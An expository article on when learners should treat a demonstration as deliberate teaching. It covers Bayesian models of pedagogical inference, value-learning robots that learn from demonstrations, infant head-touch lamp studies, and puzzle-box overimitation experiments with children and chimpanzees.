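# When a learner should treat a demonstration as deliberate teaching rather than mere action

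## The choice between two readings of a demonstration

Learning from demonstration means learning how to do something, or what someone wants, by watching that person act. Psychologists study it in children, and engineers build machines that learn this way. A demonstration is any sequence of actions and their results that a learner observes, whether or not the person acting meant to be watched.

In a simple demonstration, a man taps the top of a box and then turns a dial on the front, and a sticker drops out. An observer who wants a sticker too will certainly turn the dial, but she has to decide whether to tap the box first.

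The man's movements alone do not show whether the tap matters. It might release a catch inside the box or be a nervous habit, and the two would look the same from across the room. Knowing why he tapped would help. If he only wanted a sticker, the tap could be either, but if he was showing the observer how the box works, he presumably included it for a reason. Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum (2020), in *Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers*, describe nearly the same case, in which someone using a candy machine says "Hey, watch this!", taps the top and turns a dial. They note that a four-year-old would typically copy both actions.

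Teaching means choosing actions so that an observer learns from them, whereas merely acting means choosing them only for their results. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) calls the first showing and the second doing, and illustrates the difference with a cook preparing a chicken. Alone, she works as efficiently as she can without contaminating other food. With a complete novice beside her, she might make sure he sees her wash her hands thoroughly after touching the raw meat, so that he learns that raw meat must not touch anything else.

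An observer who believes she is watching a lesson can draw on more than the actions and their results. She can also reason from the assumption that a knowledgeable, helpful teacher chose this demonstration over the alternatives. This is called pedagogical inference. For example, the man could have turned the dial without tapping, and if the tap did nothing, a good teacher would probably have done that.

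### Signs that someone is teaching

People who teach usually signal it with ostensive cues, which show that a communication is addressed to the learner. Examples are eye contact, calling the learner's name and speech directed at the learner. *Meaning as mentalization* lists three cues that infants may recognise at four or five months: eye contact, responses that alternate with the infant's own behaviour, and the special tone adults use with babies.

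In *Natural pedagogy* (2009), the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely propose that evolution has prepared infants to treat these ostensive cues as a sign that someone is passing on general knowledge. On their account, an infant notices that an adult is addressing it, expects the adult to be referring to something, and tends to take the message as true of a whole kind of thing. If they are right, an infant whose eye the man had caught before tapping would learn something about boxes like this one, while an infant who just happened to be in the room might learn only what this man did.

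*The cultural evolution of teaching* calls the evidence for natural pedagogy unsound, noting for example that infants attend to eye contact but do not consistently prefer it to an averted gaze. Tecwyn and colleagues present a rival account alongside natural pedagogy, in which a child may have to understand that the other person intends to teach, an ability that may still be developing in the preschool years. On this account, a toddler could notice every cue and still draw no special conclusion from the tap.

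Cues don't always show whether someone is teaching. A father may smile at his daughter while he is only looking for his keys, and a craftsman may slow down to teach an apprentice without looking up. An observer therefore seldom knows for certain which reading is right and has to act on how probable each one is.

### Two ways to be wrong

If a learner mistakes mere action for a lesson, she copies an incidental feature, meaning a part of the demonstration that the demonstrator's goal does not require and that he did not mean to convey. *Children's imitation of causal action sequences* (Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a person who wipes her hands on a paper towel before opening a jar of peanut butter. Somebody who has never seen her make a sandwich might think the wiping is necessary. After watching her make a few, they would see that she always turns the lid but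 only sometimes wipes her hands.

The opposite mistake is to take a lesson for mere action and leave out a step that mattered. The novice makes this mistake if he watches the cook scrub her hands and assumes she is just fussy about cleanliness. Wiping hands and washing hands look much alike, and he has seen each only once.

Some of these mistakes are easier to notice than others. An observer who wrongly leaves out the tap gets no sticker and finds out at once. If she wrongly copies it, she gets a sticker every time, and nothing prompts her to doubt the tap until she skips it by accident or as an experiment. In the kitchen, neither mistake is visible, because a salad made with unwashed hands looks like any other salad.

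Psychologists call it overimitation when a learner copies steps of a demonstration that visibly contribute nothing to its result. Some define the word more broadly. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, use it for the near-identical reproduction of a whole sequence from beginning to end. The usual test uses a puzzle box. An adult might tap the top three times, then open a flap and take out an object, and the experimenter records whether the child taps too. Marin and colleagues caution that such boxes cover only part of what children learn by copying. For example, Nahua children in Mexico help to prepare bread offerings for the Day of the Dead. The offerings are meant to welcome the spirits of ancestors, so there is no visible outcome against which a child could check a step.

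Overimitation is not necessarily an error, though the word suggests one. Buchsbaum and colleagues point out that there is often no single right answer about what to copy, because the longer sequence might turn out to be necessary. Whether an observer was right to copy depends on what she could have known at the time, which can be quantified.

### Three models of a demonstrator

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Tecwyn and colleagues write it for this problem as

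P(h | a, o) ∝ P(o | a, h) × P(a | h) × P(h)

where h is a hypothesis about which actions release the sticker, a stands for the actions of the demonstrator and o for the outcome. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to": the observer works out the right-hand side for every hypothesis and then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

P(h) is how probable she found the hypothesis beforehand, which depends on her knowledge of physical things. P(o | a, h) is the probability of the outcome given the actions and the hypothesis. For a box that never fails, it is 1 if the hypothesis allows the outcome and 0 if it does not. P(a | h) is the probability that the demonstrator would choose these actions if the hypothesis were true. Only this last factor differs between teaching and acting, and it has three versions.

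In the first case, the demonstrator does not know how the box works. He is equally likely to perform any of the N possible sequences of actions, so P(a | h) = 1/N for every hypothesis h. This term therefore drops out of the calculation, and the observer learns only from what the box did, not from the demonstrator's choice of actions.

A demonstrator who acts for the reward knows which sequences work and picks one of them at random. Each effective sequence a then has probability P(a | h) = 1/|E(h)|, where |E(h)| is the number of effective sequences under hypothesis h. His choice now carries information, because each effective sequence is more probable under a hypothesis that allows fewer of them. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) draws the same contrast for words. A speaker who points at a random object and says whether it is a cat tells the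 learner less than one who picks a random cat and names it.

The demonstrator who teaches chooses sequences in proportion to how far they lead the learner to the truth:

P_teacher(a | h) ∝ P_learner(h | a, o)

This is circular, because the learner's belief depends on how she thinks the teacher chooses, and the teacher's choice depends on what he thinks she will believe. Shafto and colleagues start with a learner who does not expect teaching, work out what a teacher would show her, then work out what a learner who expects that teacher would conclude, and repeat until the answers stop changing. Their equations describe the result of this reasoning. They do not suppose that people carry out every round in their heads, and the mind may reach the same result in fewer steps.

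### The sticker box in numbers

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, "dial alone" and "tap then dial", and the observer considers them equally likely beforehand. The demonstrator can only turn the dial, or tap and then turn it. The observer sees the tap, the turn of the dial and the sticker.

| Demonstrator | Chance of showing the tap if the dial alone is enough | Chance of showing the tap if the tap is necessary | Probability, after watching, that the tap is necessary |
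|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know how the box works | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Acts for the sticker | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Teaches | 1/4 | 1 | 4/5 |

She learns nothing about the tap from the man who does not know the box, because he was equally likely to tap whether or not it was necessary. The man who wants a sticker would have had to tap if the tap were necessary, and would have tapped half the time if it were not. These likelihoods of 1 and 1/2 give a probability of 2/3 that the tap is necessary.

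The figure for the teacher takes one more step to calculate. He imagines a learner who thinks he is acting to get the sticker. If the dial alone is enough, he can turn only the dial, and she will be certain that it is enough when the sticker drops. If he also taps, she will give that possibility a probability of only 1/3. He chooses between the two actions in the proportion 1 to 1/3, so he taps one time in four. If the tap is necessary, he always taps, because only the full sequence yields a sticker. An observer who knows all this and sees him tap compares 1 with 1/4 and concludes that the tap is necessary with probability 4/5.

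Further rounds of the same reasoning raise her probability to 6/7, then 8/9, and on towards certainty. The result also depends on how hard the teacher tries, which Shafto and colleagues represent with a number in their model. The calculation above sets it to 1, as they do. If it is 0, the teacher picks at random among the sequences that work, just as the man who only wants a sticker does.

The inference depends just as much on what else the teacher could have shown. If he is also willing to demonstrate a failure, and he plans for a learner who takes his actions to be random, then turning the dial alone is the best lesson under both hypotheses, because whether a sticker drops shows whether the dial is enough. A learner who sees the tap instead has no reason to favour either hypothesis, so she is back at 1/2. The belief that somebody is teaching therefore does not by itself make every step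 important. It does so when leaving the step out would have been a better way to teach that it is unnecessary, and when the teacher would not have taught that it is necessary by leaving it out and letting the box fail.

Physical common sense can make an observer doubt that a demonstrated action is necessary. Suppose the man taps a separate box next to the one with the stickers, and before watching, the observer thinks there is only a 1 in 4 chance that the tap is necessary. After watching, she should put the probability at 0.25 if he does not know how the box works, 0.40 if he is trying to get a sticker, and about 0.47 if he is teaching. Extra rounds of reasoning about the teacher bring her estimate close to one half, but no higher.

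People do seem to reason somewhat like this. Shafto and colleagues had students teach the position of a hidden rectangle by marking points on a screen. Allowing for area, 87% of the points placed inside the rectangle were in its corners, where two points can determine the whole shape. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the points they learned from drew rectangles with those points in the corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not. This is good evidence that adults adjust to a teacher when the experimenter tells them there is one, but no one tells the observer at the sticker box whether she is being taught.

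The model of the man who acts for the sticker is weak in assuming that he taps idly half the time, since most people do not waste that much effort. If he would make an idle tap only one time in ten, seeing the tap raises the probability that it is necessary to about 0.91, higher than the 4/5 for the teacher. Buchsbaum and colleagues built a similar expectation into their model of children, who on earlier evidence tend to assume that adults do not perform extraneous actions. A child can therefore have good reason to copy a tap without thinking she is being taught, because she assumes the adult is competent. If she copies a useless step, that alone does not show whether she assumed the adult was teaching or just competent. To find out, experimenters have to hold the actions fixed and vary the apparent intention, as Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues (2025) did in *Children, but not capuchins,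 rationally integrate social and physical information* when they compared models of this family with the behaviour of children and monkeys.

### When copying pays

The observer should copy the tap if the probability that it is necessary, multiplied by the loss from omitting a necessary step, exceeds the loss from copying. Omitting a necessary tap might mean missing a sticker. Copying the tap takes time and effort, and the observer may also lose the chance to find out that the dial alone is enough.

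Suppose that copying the tap, whether or not it is needed, sets the observer back 0.7 times as much as leaving out a tap that was needed. She should then copy it only if the probability that it is needed is above 0.7. An observer who is sure that the man was acting to get the sticker puts this probability at 2/3 and leaves the tap out, while one who is sure that he was teaching puts it at 4/5 and copies the tap.

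Usually she is sure of neither. Write q for the probability that he is teaching rather than acting for the reward, as she judged it from his manner before he touched the box. If the dial alone is enough, the chance of seeing the tap is q/4 + (1 − q)/2, or 0.5 − 0.25q. If the tap is necessary, the chance is 1 in either case. The probability that the tap is necessary is therefore

1 / (1.5 − 0.25q)

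and this passes 0.7 once q exceeds about 0.29. She should copy the tap even when she thinks it more than twice as likely that the man only wanted a sticker.

The threshold for q rises quickly with the cost of copying. If that cost is 0.75 of the loss, q has to exceed two thirds. If it is 0.8 of the loss or more, she should leave out the tap even if she is sure that this is a lesson. If it is below two thirds of the loss, she should copy the tap even if she is sure that this is not a lesson. In this example, the question of teaching changes what she does only when the cost is between two thirds and 0.8 of the loss.

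Most taps on a box take so little time and effort that the choice of reading barely affects whether to copy them. Copying is sensible even if the demonstrator had no idea what he was doing, and a learner with time to play can drop the tap later. A field experiment in *Social Learning in the Real-World* fits this account. Its participants did not know they were in a study and saw a model use an apparatus without teaching anyone. Of the 100 who watched, 84 performed some or all of the irrelevant actions, compared with 18 of the 121 who saw no demonstration. The ease of copying explains much of this difference, though the result does not exclude other motives. The choice of reading matters more when an unnecessary step takes a lot of time or effort, or when the learner will repeat it many thousands of times, as a machine may.

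### Machines that learn what people want

Engineers face the same problem when they build a value learner, a machine that infers what people want from their behaviour instead of following a fixed objective. They build one because designers find it very hard to write down the right objective themselves, as *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) explains. The machine tries to infer a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions by how good they are for the person whose goals it is learning. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine observes behaviour and infers which rewards would make that behaviour sensible. Several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out, so the result depends heavily on what the machine assumes about the person. *Learning the Preferences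 of a Learning Agent* (2026) likewise treats a correct model of the human as instrumental in finding the right reward function. According to Ho and colleagues, the usual assumption is that the expert is only doing the task, not showing how to do it.

A literal learner assumes that the demonstrator is merely acting, while a pedagogic learner assumes that the demonstrator is teaching. Milli and Dragan illustrate the difference with a robot that has to learn whether people may walk on the grass as well as the pavement. It sees a woman keep to the pavement. If the grass were allowed and she were simply going somewhere, she would be equally likely to take either route. If she were teaching, she would cross the grass to show that it was allowed. Starting from even odds, the literal robot therefore puts the probability that the grass is forbidden at 2/3, and the pedagogic robot puts it at 1. If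 the woman was just walking, the pedagogic robot is overconfident and will go the long way round a lawn it could have crossed. The literal robot may still cut across the grass even if she was teaching. Milli and Dragan prove that the literal assumption is more robust when the robot may be wrong about the person, but the choice of robot also depends on how often people teach and how bad a trampled lawn is compared with a detour.

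## Infants and the lamp switched on with the forehead

The best-known experiments on how infants interpret a demonstration use a lamp that lights up when pressed. An adult switches it on with her forehead, and the experimenters record whether the infant later does the same. As with the tap on the sticker box, the infant has to decide whether an odd action matters, but here the infant can press the lamp by hand and find out in a second that a simpler action works.

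Meltzoff (1988) introduced the task in *Infant Imitation After a 1-Week Delay* to test whether 14-month-olds could remember an action and imitate it a week after seeing it. He needed an action that infants do not produce by chance. He sat beside the infant, leaned forward and touched his forehead to a plastic panel on top of a box, and a bulb inside the box lit up. He did this three times in 20 seconds while the infant watched from out of reach. A week later the infant had 20 seconds with the box.

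Twelve infants saw the head touch. Another 12 saw Meltzoff hold the sides of the box while he lit it with a foot switch, and 12 more saw no demonstration at the first visit. Two thirds of the infants who had seen the head touch copied it, and none of the others touched the panel with their heads. Meltzoff also counted leaning to within about 10 centimetres of the panel as copying, because some infants in bulky clothes tried to touch it but could not reach. Later experimenters kept this rule.

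### Free hands and busy hands

Copying the head touch is a strange choice for an infant whose hands are free, because one-year-olds expect other people to take an efficient route to a goal, and a hand is easier to use than a forehead. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, suspected that Meltzoff's infants had noticed that his hands were free too, and had inferred that the head must have some advantage if he chose to use it instead.

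A repeat of the experiment tested 27 infants aged 14 months. Some saw an adult light the lamp with her head while her hands were free. Others saw her do the same while she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants copied the head touch, compared with 21% when her hands were occupied. All the infants in both groups also pressed the lamp with their hands.

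Gergely and his co-authors called this rational imitation. When the adult's hands are busy, the infant can explain the head touch by the adult's lack of a free hand. Her own hands are free, so she uses them. When the adult's hands are also free, that explanation doesn't work, so the infant supposes there is another good reason to use the head and tries it herself.

This reasoning works even if the demonstrator isn't teaching and acts only for the reward, provided she acts efficiently. If any contact lights the lamp, an adult with free hands would rarely use her head, so the head touch is evidence that the head does something a hand cannot. If her hands are busy, she would use her head anyway, and the infant learns nothing from that choice.

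The infants' next actions are a problem for the earlier account. They usually tried a hand first, and the lamp lit. This gave them direct evidence that the head was unnecessary, but most of those who had seen the demonstrator's hands free still used their heads as well. *Beyond rational imitation* (Király, Csibra and Gergely, 2013) adds an objection to that account, which two of the three researchers had helped to write. Under the account, infants who did not copy were rational because a hand is more efficient, and infants who copied were also rational because they must have assumed a hidden reason, so no result could have counted against it.

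### What natural pedagogy says about the infant

Király and colleagues turned instead to Csibra and Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy, which starts from the fact that much of human culture can't be understood just by watching. Children, for example, find it easier to eat with their hands, and they can't discover a mechanical reason for using a fork by watching others use one. A learner who copied only what she understood would miss such things, but if she copied everything she would also pick up idle habits, so she needs some sign of which puzzling actions are worth learning.

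The theory makes three claims about infants, and *Natural pedagogy* gives early evidence for each. One is that infants notice when someone is addressing them. Newborns look longer at a face looking at them than at one looking away, but not when the face is upside down. They also prefer infant-directed speech to adult-directed speech, even if their parents were born deaf.

Infants also expect the person addressing them to be referring to something. Six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object only when she had first made eye contact or used infant-directed speech. When a woman greeted eight-month-olds and then looked behind a barrier, they expected to find an object there. When an adult said "It's a spoon!" while pointing behind a barrier, 13-month-olds expected a spoon in particular, but not if the voice and the pointing came from different people.

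Csibra and Gergely's boldest claim is that infants take what they learn from a demonstration addressed to them to be general, much as an adult who hears "aeroplanes fly" learns about aeroplanes as a kind, not just the ones in view. When 18-month-olds saw someone show delight or disgust at an object without addressing them, they took the reaction as that person's taste. When the person addressed them, they expected other people to share the reaction, as though it reflected something about the object.

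Infants who make these assumptions can learn something from the head touch that they could not learn from pressing the lamp. In Király and colleagues' account, the infant works out a goal, lighting the lamp, and a step towards it, touching the lamp. If the adult's hands are busy, her head is the most efficient thing to touch it with, and the infant analyses the action no further. If her hands are free, efficiency does not explain why she used her head. Because the adult is addressing the infant, the infant assumes that the unexplained part is relevant and adds a finer step, touching the lamp with the head. Later the infant carries out everything learned, pressing the lamp by hand and then leaning in to touch it with the head.

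The infant is now asking whether people normally use such a lamp this way, rather than whether the head is physically necessary. Her answer can depend heavily on whether she believes someone is teaching her. Suppose, to invent a number, that she starts out thinking there is a 1 in 10 chance that using the head is the proper way. An adult who only wants light has little reason to care about the proper way. If that adult uses her head on a whim, she is equally likely to do so whether or not it is proper, so the infant's estimate stays at 1 in 10.

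An adult who is teaching would switch on the lamp with her head every time if that were the proper way, and perhaps one time in ten if it were not. When an infant sees her do this with her hands free, the infant's estimate that it is the proper way rises from 0.1 to 0.53. If her hands are busy, she has to use her head in either case, so the estimate stays at 0.1. The infant should therefore distinguish between free and busy hands only when the adult is addressing the infant. The contrast is less sharp in life than in these figures because people also follow customs when they are alone, but rational imitation does not predict it.

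### An adult who ignores the infant

Király and colleagues tested that prediction on 69 infants aged 14 months. Half watched from a parent's lap, across a table from the adult, who called the infant's name and made eye contact between head touches. Beforehand she shuddered, told a colleague she was cold and asked for a blanket, which she either left hanging from her shoulders or held closed with both hands. The other infants were playing on the floor about two metres from the table when the adult walked in, without looking at them or speaking to them, and rang a buzzer to get their attention. A hidden light signalled when the infant was watching, so she never had to check. Ten minutes later each infant had 20 seconds with the lamp.

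Among the infants the adult had addressed, 11 of 17 copied the head touch when her hands had been free and 4 of 17 when they had been busy. Among those she had ignored, 5 of 17 copied it when her hands had been free and 8 of 18 when they had been busy. The difference between free and busy hands depended on whether the adult had addressed the infant, and this interaction was statistically significant.

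Infants can pick up a head touch from an adult who ignores them. Of the 35 infants whom the adult ignored, 13 used their heads, while none of the 24 infants in Meltzoff's control groups did. Király and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that infants re-enacted the odd action only after a communicative demonstration. Addressing the infant raised copying overall only from 37% to 44%, and its main effect was on the conditions under which infants copied. When the adult's hands were free, 11 of 17 infants copied after being addressed, against 5 of 17 after being ignored. This comparison matters most for teaching, but it is not conclusive by itself, since an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.08.

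The two settings also differed in more than eye contact and the use of a name. Heyes (2016), in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, points out that the ignored infants watched from the floor, further away, and then had to use the lamp at a table. Infants imitate less when the surroundings change between watching and acting. Király and colleagues found no significant difference in how long the two groups looked at the adult, but an infant can face someone for half a minute without clearly seeing what she does with her head.

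A second experiment tested whether infants copied the adult to please her, since in the first she had stayed for the test only if she had addressed the infant. This time she addressed every infant and had her hands free, and the infants returned a week later for the test. When she was present, 9 of 13 infants copied her, and when only a parent was there, 9 of 18 did. The groups are too small to rule out some wish to please, but half the infants tested without her still copied her. In another version, the adult stopped two centimetres short of the lamp and it stayed dark. Only 1 of 14 infants copied that, so eye contact and a friendly voice do not make infants copy just any movement.

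It is less clear what the infants had learned. The adult used her forehead, but only three of the 28 infants who copied her in the first experiment used theirs on the first attempt. Ten used their mouths, four their noses and three a cheek, and eight came close to the lamp without touching it. Király and colleagues take this as a sign that the infants had learned the aim of getting the head to the lamp and found their own ways to achieve it. Heyes suggests a much simpler explanation, in which seeing a head move may make an infant more likely to move her own, and seeing the lamp light up may draw her towards it. Together these would bring some part of her head near the lamp without her having learned that heads switch it on. This would explain why infants used their mouths and noses, but to explain why free hands made a difference, a sceptic would also have to explain how the blanket affected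 the infants.

### Distraction and posture

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suggest that infants may be too distracted by a woman suddenly wrapping herself in a blanket to notice what she does with her head. They first replicated the original result: 10 of 14 infants copied the head action when the adult's hands had been free, and 4 of 14 when her hands had been busy. For a third group, the adult wore the blanket from the start of a five-minute warm-up and kicked a ball to the infant because she could not throw it. Her hands were busy for longer and more obviously than before, so rational imitation and natural pedagogy would both predict little copying. But 11 of 15 infants used their heads, about the same proportion as in the free-hands group.

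Beisert and colleagues also tried the reverse, leaving the adult's hands free and putting two boxes with red smiley faces on the table. Copying fell to 8 of 15 infants, which did not differ significantly from either original group. They describe their results as exactly opposite to what rational imitation predicts, but only the familiar-blanket condition gave clear evidence of that. That finding is still serious, because getting used to the blanket should not have made the adult's hands any less busy.

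Király and colleagues reply that if the blanket merely distracted infants, it should also have affected those the adult ignored, who saw the same free and busy hands, but it made no difference to them. This is a fair point, though the distance to the table weakens it. They also report that infants looked at the adult for about as long in every group. Infants she addressed while her hands were busy looked slightly longer on average than the others, as one would expect if the blanket interested them. Beisert's experiments do not show whether addressing infants matters, because the adult told every infant to look at what she was doing. They do count against the idea that infants decide what to copy by considering whether the adult had a choice.

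In 2011, Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed a different explanation, which they call motor resonance. Watching an action activates an infant's own way of performing it, if she has one, which makes her likely to copy it. A 14-month-old who leans forward to touch a lamp with her head puts her hands on the table for balance. The adult's posture matches hers when the adult's hands are free and resting on the table, but not when they are clutching a blanket.

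Paulus and colleagues tested whether copying depended on where the adult's hands were or on her choice not to use them. They added two versions in which her hands were free but off the table. In one she held them in the air, and in the other they hung under a blanket fastened with a large button. In a third added version, she rested each hand on a ball on the table. Copying was most common when her hands were on the table, with or without the balls. When the experimenters later mounted the lamp so that infants could lean in without support, copying no longer differed between the versions.

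In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) respond to another 2011 paper by Paulus and colleagues, in which infants again copied less when a button fastened the blanket. An infant may not know what a button does, and may think that hands hidden under a blanket are occupied whether or not it is fastened. In one version, the adult showed that her head lit the lamp and her hand did not, and infants still copied less than when her hands had been free. But the experimenters had switched the lamp off before handing it over, so an infant who tried it with her hand could have concluded that it was broken.

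These objections remove much of the evidence against rational imitation, but they do not support it. Posture alone cannot be the explanation either, because infants readily copied Beisert's familiar adult, whose hands were wrapped in the blanket.

Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 30 infants in a laboratory and 33 slightly younger ones at home or in day care, with a delay between watching and acting. The task worked as a test of memory, since 46% of the infants used their heads, compared with 5% of those who had not seen the demonstration. Heimann and colleagues expected the usual difference depending on whether the adult's hands were free or occupied, but they found none. With samples of this size they could have missed a modest effect, but they are very unlikely to have missed one of 40 or 50 percentage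 points.

| Experiment | Copied after free hands | Copied after busy hands |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 69% | 21% |
| Király and colleagues, adult addresses the infant | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Király and colleagues, adult ignores the infant | 5 of 17 (29%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Beisert and colleagues, blanket put on just before | 10 of 14 (71%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Beisert and colleagues, blanket already familiar | – | 11 of 15 (73%) |
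| Beisert and colleagues, smiley faces on the table | 8 of 15 (53%) | – |
| Heimann and colleagues | 12 of 26 (46%) | 17 of 37 (46%) |

Heimann and colleagues note that their adult put the blanket on without shivering or saying she was cold, a difference in procedure that may matter. An infant who does not know why someone is holding a blanket may not see that her hands are unavailable. The same could apply to the infants whom Király's adult ignored, since the published procedure mentions no shudder or complaint of cold for them. If so, they failed to distinguish free from busy hands because the adult gave no reason for the blanket, not because she wasn't teaching them.

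The pretence of cold cannot fully explain the usual difference between free and busy hands, because Paulus and colleagues found that difference without it. Another group found the difference in 12-month-olds without any spoken explanation, but only when the adult's hands were visibly tied to the table. Still, an experiment that varied the shudder and the eye contact independently would be more useful than another repetition of the original.

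Infants' prior experience with the lamp may also affect whether they copy. Heyes and Király both discuss an experiment by Pinkham and Jaswal in which 18-month-olds discovered for themselves that a hand lights the lamp. An adult then addressed them and used her head while her hands were free, but they did not copy her. Király and colleagues explain that the lamp was no longer new, so the infants were not looking for instruction in how to use it. Heyes is more critical, arguing that if a minute of discovering something for themselves can override a lesson, this kind of copying will not preserve a culture's accumulated knowledge for long. Heimann's younger infants had at least 40 seconds to explore the lamp before the demonstration, and 42% of them still copied, so the effect of prior experience is not settled.

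### More than attention?

Eye contact and a familiar name could help infants learn simply by making them look. This dispute has centred on gaze following, because one of the main findings in favour of natural pedagogy is that six-month-olds follow an adult's gaze after eye contact but not after an animated cartoon has covered her face. Heyes objects that the adult looked straight ahead in one case and down in the other, so her head moved differently as she turned to the object. The infants may also have found it hard to stop thinking about the cartoon.

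Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, replaced the cartoon with something an adult might do. They showed 22 six-month-olds videos of a woman at a table with a toy on either side of her. She either looked at the infant, shivered with her eyes lowered, nodded, or did nothing, and then turned to one of the toys. The infants tended to look first at that toy if she had made eye contact or shivered, but not if she had done nothing. Nodding gave borderline results. The infants had watched her head for about 1.5 seconds when she made eye contact or shivered and 1.2 seconds when she did nothing, which fits the idea that any eye-catching movement is enough to make infants look where an adult turns.

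Szufnarowska and colleagues conclude that "one of the central pillars of natural pedagogy is false". Their sample was small, but the result contradicts the claim that young infants follow gaze only after ostensive cues. The review *Gaze following* describes another experiment in which six-month-olds followed gaze with and without such cues. These results leave open whether the cues have other effects, because natural pedagogy is mainly about what an infant concludes after looking where someone else is looking. A decisive experiment would test whether a shiver, like eye contact, leads infants to generalize what they then see to a whole kind of thing.

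According to the systematic review *Do the Eyes Have It?*, few studies have compared eye gaze with plain attention-grabbing cues, and their results conflict. In *Ostensive signals support learning from novel attention cues during infancy*, Wu and colleagues (2014) found that infants could learn to use an unfamiliar cue after seeing it paired with ostensive signals, and kept using it when the signals stopped. The researchers could not tell which aspect of the signals had helped.

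The best evidence that being addressed does more than attract attention comes from imitation. In *Why Do Child-Directed Interactions Support Imitative Learning in Young Children?*, Shneidman, Todd and Woodward (2014) showed 18-month-olds actions with no obvious purpose and measured both where the children looked and what they copied. Children copied more when the adult was addressing them, and differences in visual attention did not explain this. Where a child looks is only a rough guide to how well she is taking things in, but this experiment is a more direct test than studies of gaze following.

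*The development of social learning* (Ishikawa and Itakura, 2024) reviews evidence from the lamp task that infants consider who is demonstrating. Some infants first saw an adult look delighted at a box that held a toy, and others saw her look just as delighted at an empty one. When she then lit the lamp with her forehead, those who had seen her react to the toy were more likely to copy her. We would expect this if infants assume that a good teacher is knowledgeable, though they may also pay less attention to someone whose reactions make no sense.

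Natural pedagogy claims that infants take what adults address to them as general. If they always did, they would make many mistakes, since adults often talk to them about one particular shoe or cup. In *György Gergely replies to Marion Vorms and Olivier Morin*, Gergely answers that infants assume generality only by default, and drop the assumption when the context or a further signal shows that the adult means something narrower. This makes the theory more believable but also harder to test, because a failure to generalise can always be put down to context. Gergely also distinguishes expecting an adult to have something to convey from expecting her to point at an object. An infant could therefore look for a lesson in an action such as the head touch even when no gesture picks out an object.

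### Inherited or learned

Heyes accepts that infants attend to eye contact, to people who respond to them and to infant-directed speech, but she disputes that evolution shaped these tendencies for teaching. Animals that nobody teaches share several of them. Newly hatched quail chicks, for example, are more likely to approach a mother's call if it has previously answered their own distress calls, and animal trainers in many cultures use something like baby talk on dogs and horses. She thinks that these tendencies evolved for bonding and for learning from others in general, and that adults make children teachable, often without meaning to, as infants learn from ordinary experience that eye contact tends to come before something interesting.

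If Heyes is right, infants whom adults seldom address should be less sensitive to ostensive cues. Csibra and Gergely acknowledge that many anthropologists regard teaching children as a Western practice, which would be a problem for their theory that children inherit a readiness to learn from teaching. They reply that these anthropologists mean schooling and verbal explanation. One ethnographer, for instance, wrote that Kpelle parents in West Africa do not teach directly, but then described demonstrations, apprenticeship and corrections to children practising difficult skills.

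Evidence from outside the West gives their view some support. *Learning Process of Gaze Following* replicates the finding that six-month-olds follow gaze after communicative cues in infants of five to seven months in Vanuatu, a Pacific island nation, so the effect evidently does not require a Western upbringing. But infants in Vanuatu also hear infant-directed speech, and five months is long enough to learn what usually follows it, so the result does not rule out Heyes's explanation. To rule it out, researchers have to measure how often adults address each infant and see whether that predicts how much the infant learns from being addressed.

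Children also rely less on teaching cues as they get older. By age two, the children Shneidman and colleagues tested would copy even when nobody addressed them and no adults were talking to each other. Ishikawa and Itakura describe a similar change in gaze following, which no longer depended on eye contact at 20 months. They suggest that children have by then learned that attending to other people is useful, whether or not those people are trying to communicate. The toddlers Tecwyn and colleagues tested on a two-step box also ignored teaching cues, and older children will copy useless steps from adults who never address them.

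## Children and the puzzle box with unnecessary steps

In the lamp task, using the forehead is odd but does light the lamp. Puzzle-box experiments include a step that contributes nothing, and the box is often transparent, so the child can see that the step is unnecessary. Children of three and older usually copy it anyway. They may think they are being taught, but they may also misunderstand how the box works, believe that this is how people do it, or want to be like the person they watched.

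### Chimpanzees and children with the same box

*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) reported the first such experiment, which compared children with chimpanzees. It used two boxes that were identical except that one was clear and the other opaque. A reward lay in a tube behind a door on the front. A bolt on top covered a hole that led only to a barrier. The demonstrator hit the bolt three times, moved it aside and put a metal tool into the top hole, where it struck the barrier. Then she opened the front door and used the tool to get the reward. With the clear box, an observer could see that the tool never reached the tube from above.

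Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda watched three demonstrations before their first attempt. Six started with the opaque box, and a median of 59% of their tool insertions went into the useless top hole. When the same animals moved to the clear box, the figure fell to 6%. The other six started with the clear box and mostly ignored the top hole (a median of 0%). They went on ignoring it with the opaque box (8%), so they could apparently use what they had learned even when they could no longer see inside.

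These chimpanzees could copy details when they had reason to. Those that had seen the demonstrator lift the front door nearly always lifted it, while those that had seen her slide it aside lifted it about a third of the time. They also understood enough to see why the top hole was useless. In separate tests they usually chose a rake that would touch a piece of food rather than one that would miss it, and food they could reach rather than food behind a clear barrier.

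Sixteen children aged three and four in Scotland then tried the same boxes, with stickers as the reward. Children in a pilot study had told the experimenter that the game was about copying and had been eager to show her how well they could copy, so she left the room during each attempt. The children still copied the useless steps, whether or not they could see inside the box.

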